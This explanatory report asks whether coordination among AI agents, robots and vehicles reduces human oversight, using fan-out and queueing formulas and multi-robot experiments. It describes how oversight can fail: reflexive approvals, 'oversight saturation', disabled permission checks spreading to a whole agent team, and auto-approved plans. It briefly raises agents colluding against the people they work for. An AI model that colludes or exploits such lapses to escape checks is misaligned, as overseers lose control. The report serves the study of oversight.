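# Can coordination among AI agents reduce the human oversight they need?

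## What counts as oversight, and what counts as coordination?

Agents are robots, self-driving vehicles and AI programs that can carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Few run without any human attention. Somebody watches a screen, answers when the agent gets stuck, approves a risky action or checks the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Oversight costs money and limits how many agents an organisation can run.

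If one agent takes an hour of a person's day, ten agents that work independently take roughly ten hours, and perhaps a little more because the person has to keep switching between them. Agents that work together might need less. For example, a robot that finds a blocked corridor can warn the other nine, so the operator deals with the corridor only once. But agents that work together also wait for one another and build on one another's output, and when that goes wrong, a person has to fix the problem. Ten cooperating agents could plausibly need three times the attention of one, or fifteen times. The amount depends a good deal on which kinds of attention one counts and on what "working together" means.

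### The work that people do

Oversight load is the human time that agents take up. It has at least five components:

- monitoring, where a person watches the agents whether or not anything happens;
- answering requests, where an agent stops and asks for information or a decision;
- approving, where an agent proposes an action and waits for a yes;
- taking over, where a person interrupts the agent and redirects it or does the work by hand;
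- reviewing, where a person checks and corrects the result afterwards.

Monitoring takes time for every hour the agents run, requests and approvals take time per event, and review takes time per piece of output. An hour of one is a poor substitute for an hour of another, because people doing each kind of oversight see different things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level command.

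Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who used programming agents. The developers rarely watched an agent live. They talked most about reviewing its code afterwards, but they also did a lot before it started, by writing instructions and lists of forbidden actions and by drafting a plan with the agent. Listing a forbidden action amounts to refusing approval in advance, so the time this takes is also part of the oversight load, and leaving it out will overstate the saving.

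The developers planned up front to reduce later repairs and split the work into small tasks, which is probably why they could do so little monitoring. They spent some of the time this saved on review at the end. When an agent fixed one fault, some developers felt they had to reread all of its code, since the fix might have changed something elsewhere. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents mostly got small jobs. The balance between planning, monitoring and review may be different for agents that run for hours.

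Users of Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, make a similar exchange as they gain experience, approving less and interrupting more. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same span, interruptions rise from 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Oversight would therefore appear to fall sharply if measured only by approvals, but to rise if measured by interruptions.

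### Three ways to measure the load

People who say that a system "needs less supervision" may mean less human time per agent, less human time in total, or less human time per unit of work done safely. One of these can fall while another rises.

Suppose an office runs four programming agents, each working alone. Each day, each agent takes 30 minutes of a supervisor's time and finishes five jobs correctly. The office then lets the agents share what they learn. Each now needs only 18 minutes of supervision a day, so the office runs ten of them.

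| | Four separate agents | Ten that share, and work well together | Ten that share, and get in each other's way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time per agent | 30 min | 18 min | 18 min |
| Total human time | 120 min | 180 min | 180 min |
| Sound jobs finished | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Human time per sound job | 6 min | 3.6 min | 7.2 min |

Time per agent has fallen by 40% and total time has risen by half. Whether the office is better off depends on the bottom row, which can't be worked out from the first two measures alone. A job with a hidden fault does not count as sound, and the time someone later spends finding and repairing the fault counts as human time.

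The pessimistic column is plausible. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single language-model agents with several team designs across 260 configurations, holding tools, instructions and computing budget constant. Depending on the task and the design, teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent (on financial reasoning that splits into separate parts) to 70% worse (on planning where each step depends on the last). These figures are for task performance and don't include human time, but they show that coordination can change the amount of good work by a larger percentage than most plausible savings in supervision.

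Time per agent affects fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise before performance falls below an acceptable level. Total time determines the payroll, but a daily total doesn't show when the work arrives. To account for timing, one needs the offered load, the average number of people whom requests would keep busy if no request had to wait. Time per unit of safe work is the best of the three measures for judging whether coordination reduces the oversight that agents need, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because somebody has to find out which work was safe.

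### From working alone to taking orders

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions in response to one another. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, give the example of robots collecting packages in a warehouse. The robots share a goal, but if each picks a package at random, two may set off for the same one. If each robot announces which package it is going for, the others can choose differently. Karam and colleagues count this as coordination only because the announcement affects what the other robots decide.

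Engineers have classified coordination separately for each kind of machine. For road vehicles, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), an engineering association's standard, defines four classes. In the first three, vehicles share their current state, share their intentions or seek agreement on a plan such as a merge. *CoSafe* (2026) describes the fourth as one in which an authorised body, such as a fleet operations centre, tells particular vehicles what to do. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) adds categories for machines that pursue a common goal, as in a mine or a taxi fleet. For language-model agents, Anthropic classifies the ways of running several Claude Code sessions partly by whether the user, a lead agent or a script coordinates the work.

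These schemes fit reasonably well on one scale, from agents that ignore each other to agents that take orders. In the table, a platoon is a line of vehicles that follow a leader closely under automatic control, and an orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results.

| Form | Robots | Vehicles | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each robot picks a package at random | A car relies on its own sensors alone | Several sessions each report only to the user |
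| Shared information | A robot reports a blocked corridor to the rest | A car sends images of a pedestrian whom another car cannot see | Sessions send their findings to one another |
| Agreed division of work | Robots bid for tasks and claim them | A digger loads a truck, which signals when it is full and hauls the load away | Agents claim jobs from a common list |
| Joint planning | Robots plan how to carry a package too large for one | Two cars negotiate how to cross a narrow bridge | Agents debate the cause of a bug and record what they agree on |
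| Following a leader | Robots hold formation behind one that picks the route | Trucks drive in a platoon | Agents take over the lead agent's permission settings |
| Direction by an orchestrator | A central program assigns a package to each robot | A control centre directs a fleet of driverless taxis | A lead agent hands out parts of a task and combines the results |

The rows overlap. Warg and colleagues note that a platoon could belong to either of two classes, depending on whether the trucks form one fleet with a common destination or have only met on the motorway. Many systems also use several forms at once. In the design *CoSafe* proposes, every automated vehicle shares information by sending its position and planned path to a roadside unit. The unit then directs the vehicles it has flagged as unsafe by sending each a safer path.

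The language-model entry for following a leader is the loosest fit in the table, but it has a practical consequence. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that if the user has switched off permission checks for the lead agent, every agent the lead starts also runs without them. One human decision then covers the whole team, which saves human effort, as one hopes a leader will, but is also a good reason to worry about that decision.

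Closer coordination reduces human work only through particular mechanisms. Most of them rely on shared state, meaning information that several agents read and act on, such as a common map, plan, memory or warning. In *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) argue that a robot joining a working team should inherit what the team knows about the building instead of exploring it from scratch. The shared map prevents a call to an operator if the robot would otherwise have got stuck and made one. But an outdated map can cause calls, and Yan and colleagues list stale information among the unsolved problems.

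Coordination can also create work. In Claude Code's teams, agents sometimes forget to mark a job as finished, which blocks every job that depends on it, and Anthropic advises the user to check whether the work is done. The agents' permission requests all arrive in the lead agent's session, but the user still has to answer every one. Anthropic suggests three to five agents for most work and warns that adding more increases communication and conflicts.

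### Needing less oversight and merely receiving less

The time people spend overseeing agents can fall because the agents need less help to stay as safe, or because people stop giving that help. Let N be the least human time that keeps serious errors at or below an agreed rate, and H the time people actually give. Coordination reduces the need for oversight when it lowers N. If only H falls, the need is unchanged, and once H drops below N, serious errors exceed the agreed rate, possibly without anybody noticing.

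From outside, agents that receive less oversight are easy to mistake for agents that need less. If a supervisor has 100 minutes a day for review and goes from 10 agents to 40, the time for each agent falls from 10 minutes to 2.5, even though no agent has improved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the end state of this process "oversight saturation", when agents produce more than people can examine and reviewers start to approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

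Reflexive approval provides little oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

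Replacing the human approvals with that check saves a lot of time and, on this evidence, sacrifices little protection. That looks like a real fall in N, at least for this one component of the load. But Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers had no code of their own at risk, and the check still let through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Business customers who use the automatic mode also submit about 25% more code changes, and if people review those changes, that uses up some of the saved time.

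The automatic check supervises agents one at a time, so it is not coordination. When a single Claude Code agent presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that people do read plans. In a Claude Code team, by contrast, when a member submits a plan to the lead agent, the software approves it immediately, and neither the lead nor the user reviews it. The member's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. The user therefore has fewer plans to review, but the arrangement does not improve the plans.

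*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents demonstrate they are reliable before developers relax the approval requirements. A team of agents would have to demonstrate this as a team, since agents that are reliable separately can still fail when they work together.

A real reduction in the need for oversight can also disappear in operation, in three ways. Agents may all need help at the same time, as driverless taxis did when a blackout darkened traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, and there may then be too few supervisors. They may repeat one another's mistakes, so that a wrong entry in a shared map or plan spoils every agent's work. Or they may collude, cooperating against the interests of the people they work for or of third parties.

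## How many agents can one person supervise when each works alone?

To measure how much coordination reduces the attention agents need, we have to know how much they need without it. Roboticists estimate this from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring performance back to that level.

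Suppose an agent runs for 10 minutes on its own and then needs two minutes of help. During those 10 minutes the operator can help five other agents for two minutes each, and returns to the first just as it needs help again. One person can therefore supervise six:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1 = 10/2 + 1 = 6

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives this formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, IT/(IT + NT). Here that share is 2/12, so six robots take up all of the person's time.

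The "+ 1" stands for the agent that is getting help. That agent may keep working, as a car keeps moving while somebody steers it, or it may stop, as a factory robot does while somebody sets it up. If agents stop during help, only five of the six are working at any moment.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. At half speed, the robots in the example could run alone for 20 minutes and fan-out would rise to 11, but 11 robots at half speed do less than six at full speed. Longer instructions can also increase neglect time, but the time spent writing them counts as interaction time (IT).

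### Tests with simulated robots

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea with a computer game in which each player had 18 robots and had to find ten targets in an unexplored maze. The player steered a robot by dragging a marker to where the robot should go. All the robots had the same controls, but there were three types. Simple robots stopped at obstacles, bouncing robots deflected off them and kept trying to get closer to the marker, and planning robots could see a short way ahead and worked out a path. Players raced each other in groups of eight for cash prizes, because some volunteers in earlier trials had taken their pay and hardly tried.

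Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

| Type of robot | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, therefore depends on the robot and the task at least as much as on the person. A single fan-out figure means little unless the robot and task are specified.

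Olsen and Wood couldn't time the interactions directly, since most of the work happens in the player's head, so they estimated the interaction time by dividing the average time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. If the formula is right, the result should be about the same for every type of robot, because the controls were the same. In the denser maze, the estimates were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, and the differences were not statistically significant.

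The agreement was worse when Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Slowing the bouncing robots to a fifth of their top speed raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44, but it also raised the effort per robot by almost 40%. They attribute the added effort to watching more robots and switching between them. If they are right, IT grows with the number of agents, and a formula that treats it as constant will overestimate fan-out for large teams.

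Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing a robot at a random location, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were much too high. Players redirected robots early when they saw them heading for a dead end, and often gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with distant ones. So even if an agent can run alone for an hour, its supervisor may intervene sooner or give it a shorter task.

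Olsen and Wood (2004) describe finding a plateau as one possible way to measure fan-out. They suppose for illustration that it might lie between 4 and 12 robots, then choose a quicker method. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) credits them with finding a plateau at about eight robots, after which extra robots brought diminishing returns. Eight is plausible, but it isn't a finding of the 2004 paper, which contains no such measurement.

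Much larger numbers also appear in the literature, but usually for operators who command a whole group at once, which is a different job from helping robots one by one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles by commanding them as a group.

### Waiting, switching and losing track

An operator can reach a fan-out of six only if each agent needs help just as the operator finishes with another, which leaves the operator no idle time. In practice, requests bunch up and agents have to wait.

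Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of unmanned aircraft, add the waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The wait depends on how many agents there are. Suppose neglect and interaction times vary randomly (exponentially, in the standard model) around the same averages of 10 and two minutes. With six agents, a request waits 2.8 minutes on average. About two agents are out of action at any moment, yet the operator is idle 19% of the time. With four agents, the average wait is 1.3 minutes, and putting that into the formula gives a fan-out of four. Random timing alone therefore reduces the fan-out from six to four, even if the operator makes no mistakes.

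Waits grow much faster than the number of agents. The NASA researchers Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, modelled a remote pilot who handles radio calls for several air taxis. They took the length of the calls, about 14 seconds, from an experiment with 12 licensed pilots and simulated their timing. With four aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited about six seconds. With 12, the pilot was busy 80% of the time and a call waited 56 seconds. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which operators performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. This pilot would stay between those limits only with 6 to 10 aircraft. Even that range is generous, because the model covers only radio calls and lets the pilot switch between calls instantly, which they acknowledge is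 a best case.

Agents may also wait because nobody has noticed that they need help. Human-factors researchers call this a loss of situation awareness, the ability to perceive and understand what is happening and anticipate what comes next. Cummings and Mitchell tried to measure the delay it causes. In their experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences and changed the plan when something unexpected happened. On average, aircraft waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another aircraft, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention.

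Including both kinds of wait lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest for the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. But more help wasn't always better. Users of a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

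Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Cummings and Mitchell also assumed that operators had lost awareness if they were inactive while an aircraft needed attention, but some may have been thinking. Still, the gap between 35 and 264 seconds is large. An operator may look idle because they have spare capacity or because they have missed something.

Switching between robots takes time even when the operator notices every request. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, working out its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. To work out the situation, an operator who drives robots through their front cameras, for instance, has to remember or look up what is behind each one. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this step limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become. If it adds one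 minute to each interaction in the example, fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3 even with no waiting.

Software can choose which robot the operator attends to next, but it may keep choosing one that would be better abandoned, such as a robot with a broken wheel. It may also slow the operator down, since an operator who doesn't know why the software picked a robot has more to work out after switching to it.

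### A pool of supervisors

An organisation with many agents can send each request to whichever supervisor is free, rather than assigning each agent to a particular person. It then helps to know how often requests arrive when every supervisor is busy.

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, study this question for remote supervisors who take control of self-driving cars during dangerous merges. A car that is about to merge can't wait, so a request made when no supervisor is free is a coverage failure. They calculate the share of requests that fail this way with the Erlang loss formula, which engineers have long used to decide how many lines a telephone exchange needs.

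The formula needs only the number of supervisors, k, and the offered load, a, which is the rate of requests multiplied by the average time each takes. Suppose i supervisors are busy. New requests raise that number at a constant rate, while the chance that somebody finishes is proportional to i. In the long run the number must go up from i − 1 to i as often as it comes back down, and for this to happen the pool must spend a/i times as long with i people busy as with i − 1. Multiplying these ratios together gives each i a weight of aⁱ/i!. The share of time when all k are busy is therefore

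B(k) = (aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Requests that arrive at random are no more likely to come at a good moment than at a bad one, so B(k) is also the share of requests that find nobody free. To avoid the factorials, one can start with no supervisors, where every request fails, and add them one at a time:

B(0) = 1, and B(k) = aB(k−1) / (k + aB(k−1))

If an organisation has 60 agents that work independently, and each asks for help once an hour with a request that takes two minutes, the agents need 120 minutes of help per hour, so a = 2. The recursion gives B(1) = 2/3, B(2) = 0.4, B(3) = 0.211, B(4) = 0.095 and B(5) = 0.037.

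| Supervisors | Agents per supervisor | Requests that find nobody free | Failures per hour | Share of time each supervisor is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 40% | 24 | 60% |
| 3 | 20 | 21% | 12.6 | 53% |
| 4 | 15 | 9.5% | 5.7 | 45% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 39% |
| 6 | 10 | 1.2% | 0.7 | 33% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.09% | 0.05 | 25% |

Two supervisors would miss 40% of requests for help, even though they would be enough under the simple fan-out formula. Each agent runs for 58 minutes and needs two minutes of help, so by that formula one person could supervise 30. Five supervisors would miss about 3.7% of requests, or roughly one every 27 minutes, and each would be idle 61% of the time. They need this idle time to be available when requests arrive, so if a manager tries to fill it with other work, more requests will be missed. Whether 3.7% is acceptable depends on what happens to an agent that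 gets no help. Answering 99.9% of requests immediately would require eight supervisors.

Sharing the supervisors makes a large difference. If each of the five looked after 12 agents of their own, each would face an offered load of 0.4, and the supervisor would be busy for 29% of requests (0.4/1.4). The people and the workload would be the same, but a request could fail while the other four supervisors were idle.

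Larger pools need fewer supervisors per agent. Five separate organisations, each with 60 agents and five supervisors, employ 25 supervisors in total. If they merged, the offered load would be 10 and 15 supervisors would achieve the same 3.7%. Each person could then cover 20 agents, up from 12. The larger pool needs proportionally fewer people in reserve because random variation shrinks relative to the average. If nobody ever had to wait, the number of people busy would typically vary by about √a, which is 1.4 around an average of 2 but only 3.2 around an average of 10.

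In a large pool, however, supervisors are less likely to know the agent that calls them, so they have more to work out before they can help. In this example, if the merged organisation kept all 25 supervisors, the average request would have to nearly double in length, from two minutes to about 3.8, to cancel the benefit of pooling and bring the failure rate back to 3.7%.

None of this saving requires the agents to coordinate. If a company connects its robots and merges its control rooms at the same time, it may attribute an improvement to connecting the robots when it came from merging the control rooms.

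### When requests can wait

The loss formula suits requests that are useless if nobody answers at once. Many are less urgent. A programming agent that needs permission to run a command can usually wait a minute, and so can a warehouse robot parked out of the way. For these a queue is the better model, and the related Erlang C formula gives the share of requests that have to wait:

C(k) = kB(k) / (k − a(1 − B(k)))

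With 60 agents and five supervisors, 6% of requests would wait, and those would wait 40 seconds on average. The share is higher than the loss formula's 3.7%, which is calculated as if requests disappeared when every supervisor was busy, because requests that wait still take up a supervisor later. With three supervisors, 44% of requests would wait, for two minutes on average, which might be tolerable for office software. With two supervisors, the queue would grow without limit because requests would arrive as fast as two people could handle them.

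Many requests fall between these extremes. A stopped car may be safe for 30 seconds but not for five minutes. With five supervisors, about 2.8% of requests would wait longer than 30 seconds, and one could count those as the coverage failures.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies the Erlang C formula to all driving in the United States. If software did all of that driving and each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours, Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts would be enough. On average, only about 2,400 of them would be busy at any moment. Most of the others are presumably needed to cover nights, days off and rush hours, so the payroll can include several times as many people as a formula puts on duty. The rate of requests comes from Waymo's test cars in California in 2018 and is a poor guide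 to today's vehicles.

### What the 60-agent baseline assumes

The 3.7% figure is based on the assumptions that supervisors are interchangeable, do nothing else and handle one request at a time, that requests arrive at a steady rate through the day, and that a request which finds nobody free doesn't come back. In practice an agent will often ask again, which adds to the load just when the supervisors are busiest. Hickert and colleagues also assume that request lengths follow an exponential distribution, which they admit is unrealistic because it allows help that takes almost no time. This matters little for the loss formula, because the result depends only on the average length, but it matters more for the queue, where a few very long requests can hold up everything behind them.

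The most important assumption is that agents ask for help independently. If one agent's request makes another's more likely, the offered load can stay at 2 while the failure rate rises sharply. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analyse a support centre where this happens by design. A car that is unsure what lies ahead sends its current state to the centre and asks for help. Software uses this to simulate several possible futures and passes them all to a pool of human operators at once, so tasks arrive in batches.

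In the 60-agent example, suppose the 60 requests an hour come in six groups of ten. The total work is unchanged, but five supervisors can take at most five requests from each group, so no supervisor is free for at least half of all requests when they arrive. Agents that work alone can also send requests at the same time, for example when they all lose the same network connection.

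## When does teamwork among robots reduce the operator's work?

The fan-out formula treats robots as separate demands on an operator's time. When robots work together, the operator's effort depends mainly on who coordinates them. An operator can use one order to direct a whole team that coordinates itself, but even two robots may be too many if the operator has to coordinate them.

### Counting commands

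Computer scientists classify programs by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, and write O(n) for work that grows in proportion to the number of items, n. Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh and several collaborators apply the same idea to operators. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, written around 2012, describe three classes of command effort:

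- constant effort, O(1), where the operator marks an area on a map and the robots divide the search among themselves;
- proportional effort, O(n), where the operator deals with each robot separately, for instance to confirm that it has found a victim;
- faster than proportional effort, O(>n), where the operator steers robots that depend on one another.

Their example of the last class is two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first.

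| Robots | Commands if one order moves the group | Commands if each robot needs its own | Pairs to keep in step if every robot depends on every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 66 |

The last column is n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs in a group of n. Going from 4 robots to 12 triples the number of separate commands but multiplies the number of pairs by 11. But few tasks link every robot to every other. Twelve robots that push boxes in fixed pairs have only six links, so the operator's effort is again proportional to n, though each pair takes a lot of effort.

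Giving orders is also only part of the operator's work. Suppose 12 robots each need a new order once an hour, which takes a minute to give, and each gets stuck once an hour and needs two minutes of help. The operator then spends 12 minutes an hour giving orders and 24 helping stuck robots. A single group order cuts the total from 36 minutes to 25, but the time spent helping still grows with the number of robots, because a group order doesn't free a stuck robot.

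### Keeping robots in step by hand

Lewis and colleagues measure the extra work with a quantity they call coordination demand. If the operator has to spend part of a robot's neglect time (NT) on the robots it works with, to keep them synchronised, that part is the occupied time (OT), and

coordination demand = OT/NT

A coordination demand of 0 means the operator is free until the robot needs help again, and 1 means the operator is never free. Suppose a robot runs for 10 minutes after two minutes of help. If the operator spends five of those 10 minutes on the robot's partner, coordination demand is 0.5 and the pair occupies the operator for seven minutes in every 12. One person could then supervise three or four such robots, compared with six that work independently.

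*Assessing coordination overhead in control of robot teams* (2007) applies the measure to box pushing. Fourteen people used two simulated robots to push a box along a hallway, and could play a simple matching game when they had time. When they drove the robots directly, nobody had time to play, so coordination demand was 1. When they could mark points on a map for the robots to drive to, both robots moved at once and the operators had some free time. They had less free time when the robots were different models, because unequal pushes kept turning the box.

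In a second experiment, automating cooperation between robots reduced the operator's work. Wang, Wang and Lewis (2008), in *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots*, had 19 people search simulated buildings with three explorer robots, which could map but had no cameras, and three inspector robots, which had cameras but couldn't map. Operators could mark a victim only in an area that an explorer had already mapped. In one condition the operator moved all six robots, and in another each explorer automatically followed its own inspector.

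With automatic following, operators spent less time controlling robots, and coordination demand for the inspectors fell sharply. Operators found somewhat more victims, though the difference could have been chance (p = 0.07), and explored no more of the building. This is fairly direct evidence that coordination among robots can save human time without making the results worse, at least for six robots in 15-minute trials.

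Coordination demand can be a misleading measure. Giving the explorers a longer sensing range raised their coordination demand, yet operators found more victims. The operators seem to have used the longer range to plan longer routes, which took more time to enter. Demand can also be low because the operator has forgotten about some of the robots, as happened in several trials.

More recent software can take over the pushing too. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for nine small robots in which the operator drags a virtual copy of the box to where it should go. The robots surround the real box, make contact, turn to face the goal and push. If the formation breaks, they make contact again. A task that took all of an operator's attention in 2007 now needs one gesture. But if the operator moves one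 of the robots by hand during a push, the others stop and wait for it. Patel and colleagues studied how pairs of operators communicate, and did not compare the gesture with steering by hand.

### Letting the robots plan their own search

Search requires less coordination than box pushing because each robot can look around by itself, but somebody has to stop two robots from searching the same room. In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots* (Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009), people chose routes for 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots and watched their cameras for victims. Performance rose between four and eight robots and fell between eight and 12, while workload rose at each step. The researchers put the limit for this kind of direct control at between 8 and 12 robots.

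*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (2010) also tested the two parts of the job separately. People who only had to explore, by choosing the robots' routes, covered about as much ground as people doing the whole job and reported a similar workload. People who only had to watch for victims found twice as many with 12 robots as people doing the whole job, and reported a much lower workload. Choosing routes was therefore the bottleneck, and the paper concludes that it is the best part of the job to automate.

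Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010), in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, tried this with 60 people working in pairs, each pair in charge of 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes. Half of the pairs chose the routes themselves. For the other half, the robots combined their laser scans in a shared map, and each picked the route it estimated would reveal the most unknown space. Each robot gave less weight to places where another was already heading, and sent its own destination to nearby robots. The operators watched the cameras and freed robots that got stuck.

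| Average per pair of operators | Robots plan routes | Operators plan routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Area explored (m²) | 730 | 639 |
| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 69.7 | 43.1 |
| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 31.4 | 18.6 |

The robots that planned their own routes hardly ever stopped. In the other group, about four of the 24 robots never received a route, and nearly eight more received only one. Both groups found about the same number of victims per square metre, so the robots that planned their own routes found more victims because they covered more area.

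The operators also missed about 40% more victims per square metre when the robots planned the routes, so the larger area doesn't explain the extra misses. Operators who hadn't chosen a robot's route probably took longer to work out where it was and what its camera showed. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), which covers a larger version of the experiment, also reports that automatic planning improved performance but may have weakened situation awareness. If missing a victim counts as a serious error, finding more victims in total doesn't show that the robots needed less oversight.

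We also can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from teamwork, because the robots began to navigate by themselves and to coordinate their routes at the same time. Twenty-four robots that navigated well without coordinating might have achieved much of the same improvement.

Pairs of operators could choose how to share the 24 robots. Those who supervised all the robots together found more victims than those who divided them. Either the shared supervision or the automation may explain this, because 8 of the 11 pairs that worked together had robots that planned their own routes, compared with 3 of the 12 pairs that divided them.

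### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest field tests come from OFFSET, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, in which robots searched mock towns on army training grounds. At its final exercise, in November 2021, one person on Taranta's team commanded 174 vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of another team's commanders at the same exercise (*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, 2023).

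The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders such as "surveil this building". Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. Drones with low batteries could hand their task to a replacement. In an Oregon State University article, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

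Two commanders took turns over 12 recorded shifts. Every five seconds, software estimated their workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from signals such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. The average was 46.6, and 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) were 60 or more, which the software classed as overload. That is about half an hour in 17 hours. Based on this evidence, Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title.

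The commander's workload varied considerably around the average. On the day official visitors came, the team launched as many of its 91 real vehicles as possible at once, and the commander was overloaded for 16% of the first 35 minutes. After the visitors left, this fell to 5%, even though the commander had added 30 simulated vehicles. The pace of launches and the stress of being watched probably contributed more to the overload than the number of robots did.

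The 3.1% is also less precise than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which one commander considered the largest part of the job. Instead, they used an average from a model of a different task, which doesn't rise when the commander has too much to look at. The noise meter kept failing, and stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. The commanders' own ratings were lower, at 33 on average. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had used it for years, so a newly trained soldier might find the work harder.

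The commander also relied on other people. Drones flew for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, and people changed the batteries by hand. Others watched for accidents, ran the software that assigned the vehicles, and walked through the launch area with a device that "revived" drones hit in the mock battle. Adams and colleagues measured only the commander's workload, and had no comparison group in which the vehicles worked separately. The exercise therefore shows that one expert can command a swarm of this size, but not how many human hours the robots' teamwork saved.

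### Commands that come too early

Neglect by the operator usually makes a robot's performance worse, but it can improve a swarm's. After an order, the robots need time to spread out, line up or settle into formation, and a new order may arrive before they finish. Swarm researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". It exists when the swarm would reach a new goal sooner if the operator waited for some time before giving the order than if they gave it immediately, even counting the wait.

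Suppose a flock of drones needs 30 seconds to agree on a common heading, and the operator wants it to turn right. If the operator gives the order at once, each drone turns right from a different heading, the flock splits, and regrouping and turning take 90 seconds. If the operator waits 30 seconds, the drones turn together in another 20, for a total of 50. An operator who doesn't know to wait may see the drones flying in different directions and step in before they have agreed on a heading.

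Something similar happened on the visitors' day at OFFSET. After a mass launch, many vehicles block each other's way, but they usually sort this out by themselves, so commanders normally wait. With visitors watching, the commander started ordering vehicles to clear the blockages sooner than usual, and was overloaded for part of the first five minutes. Adams and colleagues don't report whether these orders slowed the swarm, so the episode is evidence of extra work for the commander, but only suggestive evidence of neglect benevolence.

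Swarms sometimes do better when a person steers them. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people steered a simulated swarm that had to collect information at scattered points. An algorithm written for the task did better than the people in open surroundings, but among walls and obstacles, people who could select groups of robots and change the robots' behaviour did better than the algorithm. Steering a swarm is difficult because its designers fix its behaviour in advance, in rules for how each robot reacts to its neighbours. An operator therefore has few ways to change that behaviour during a mission and can't easily predict the effect.

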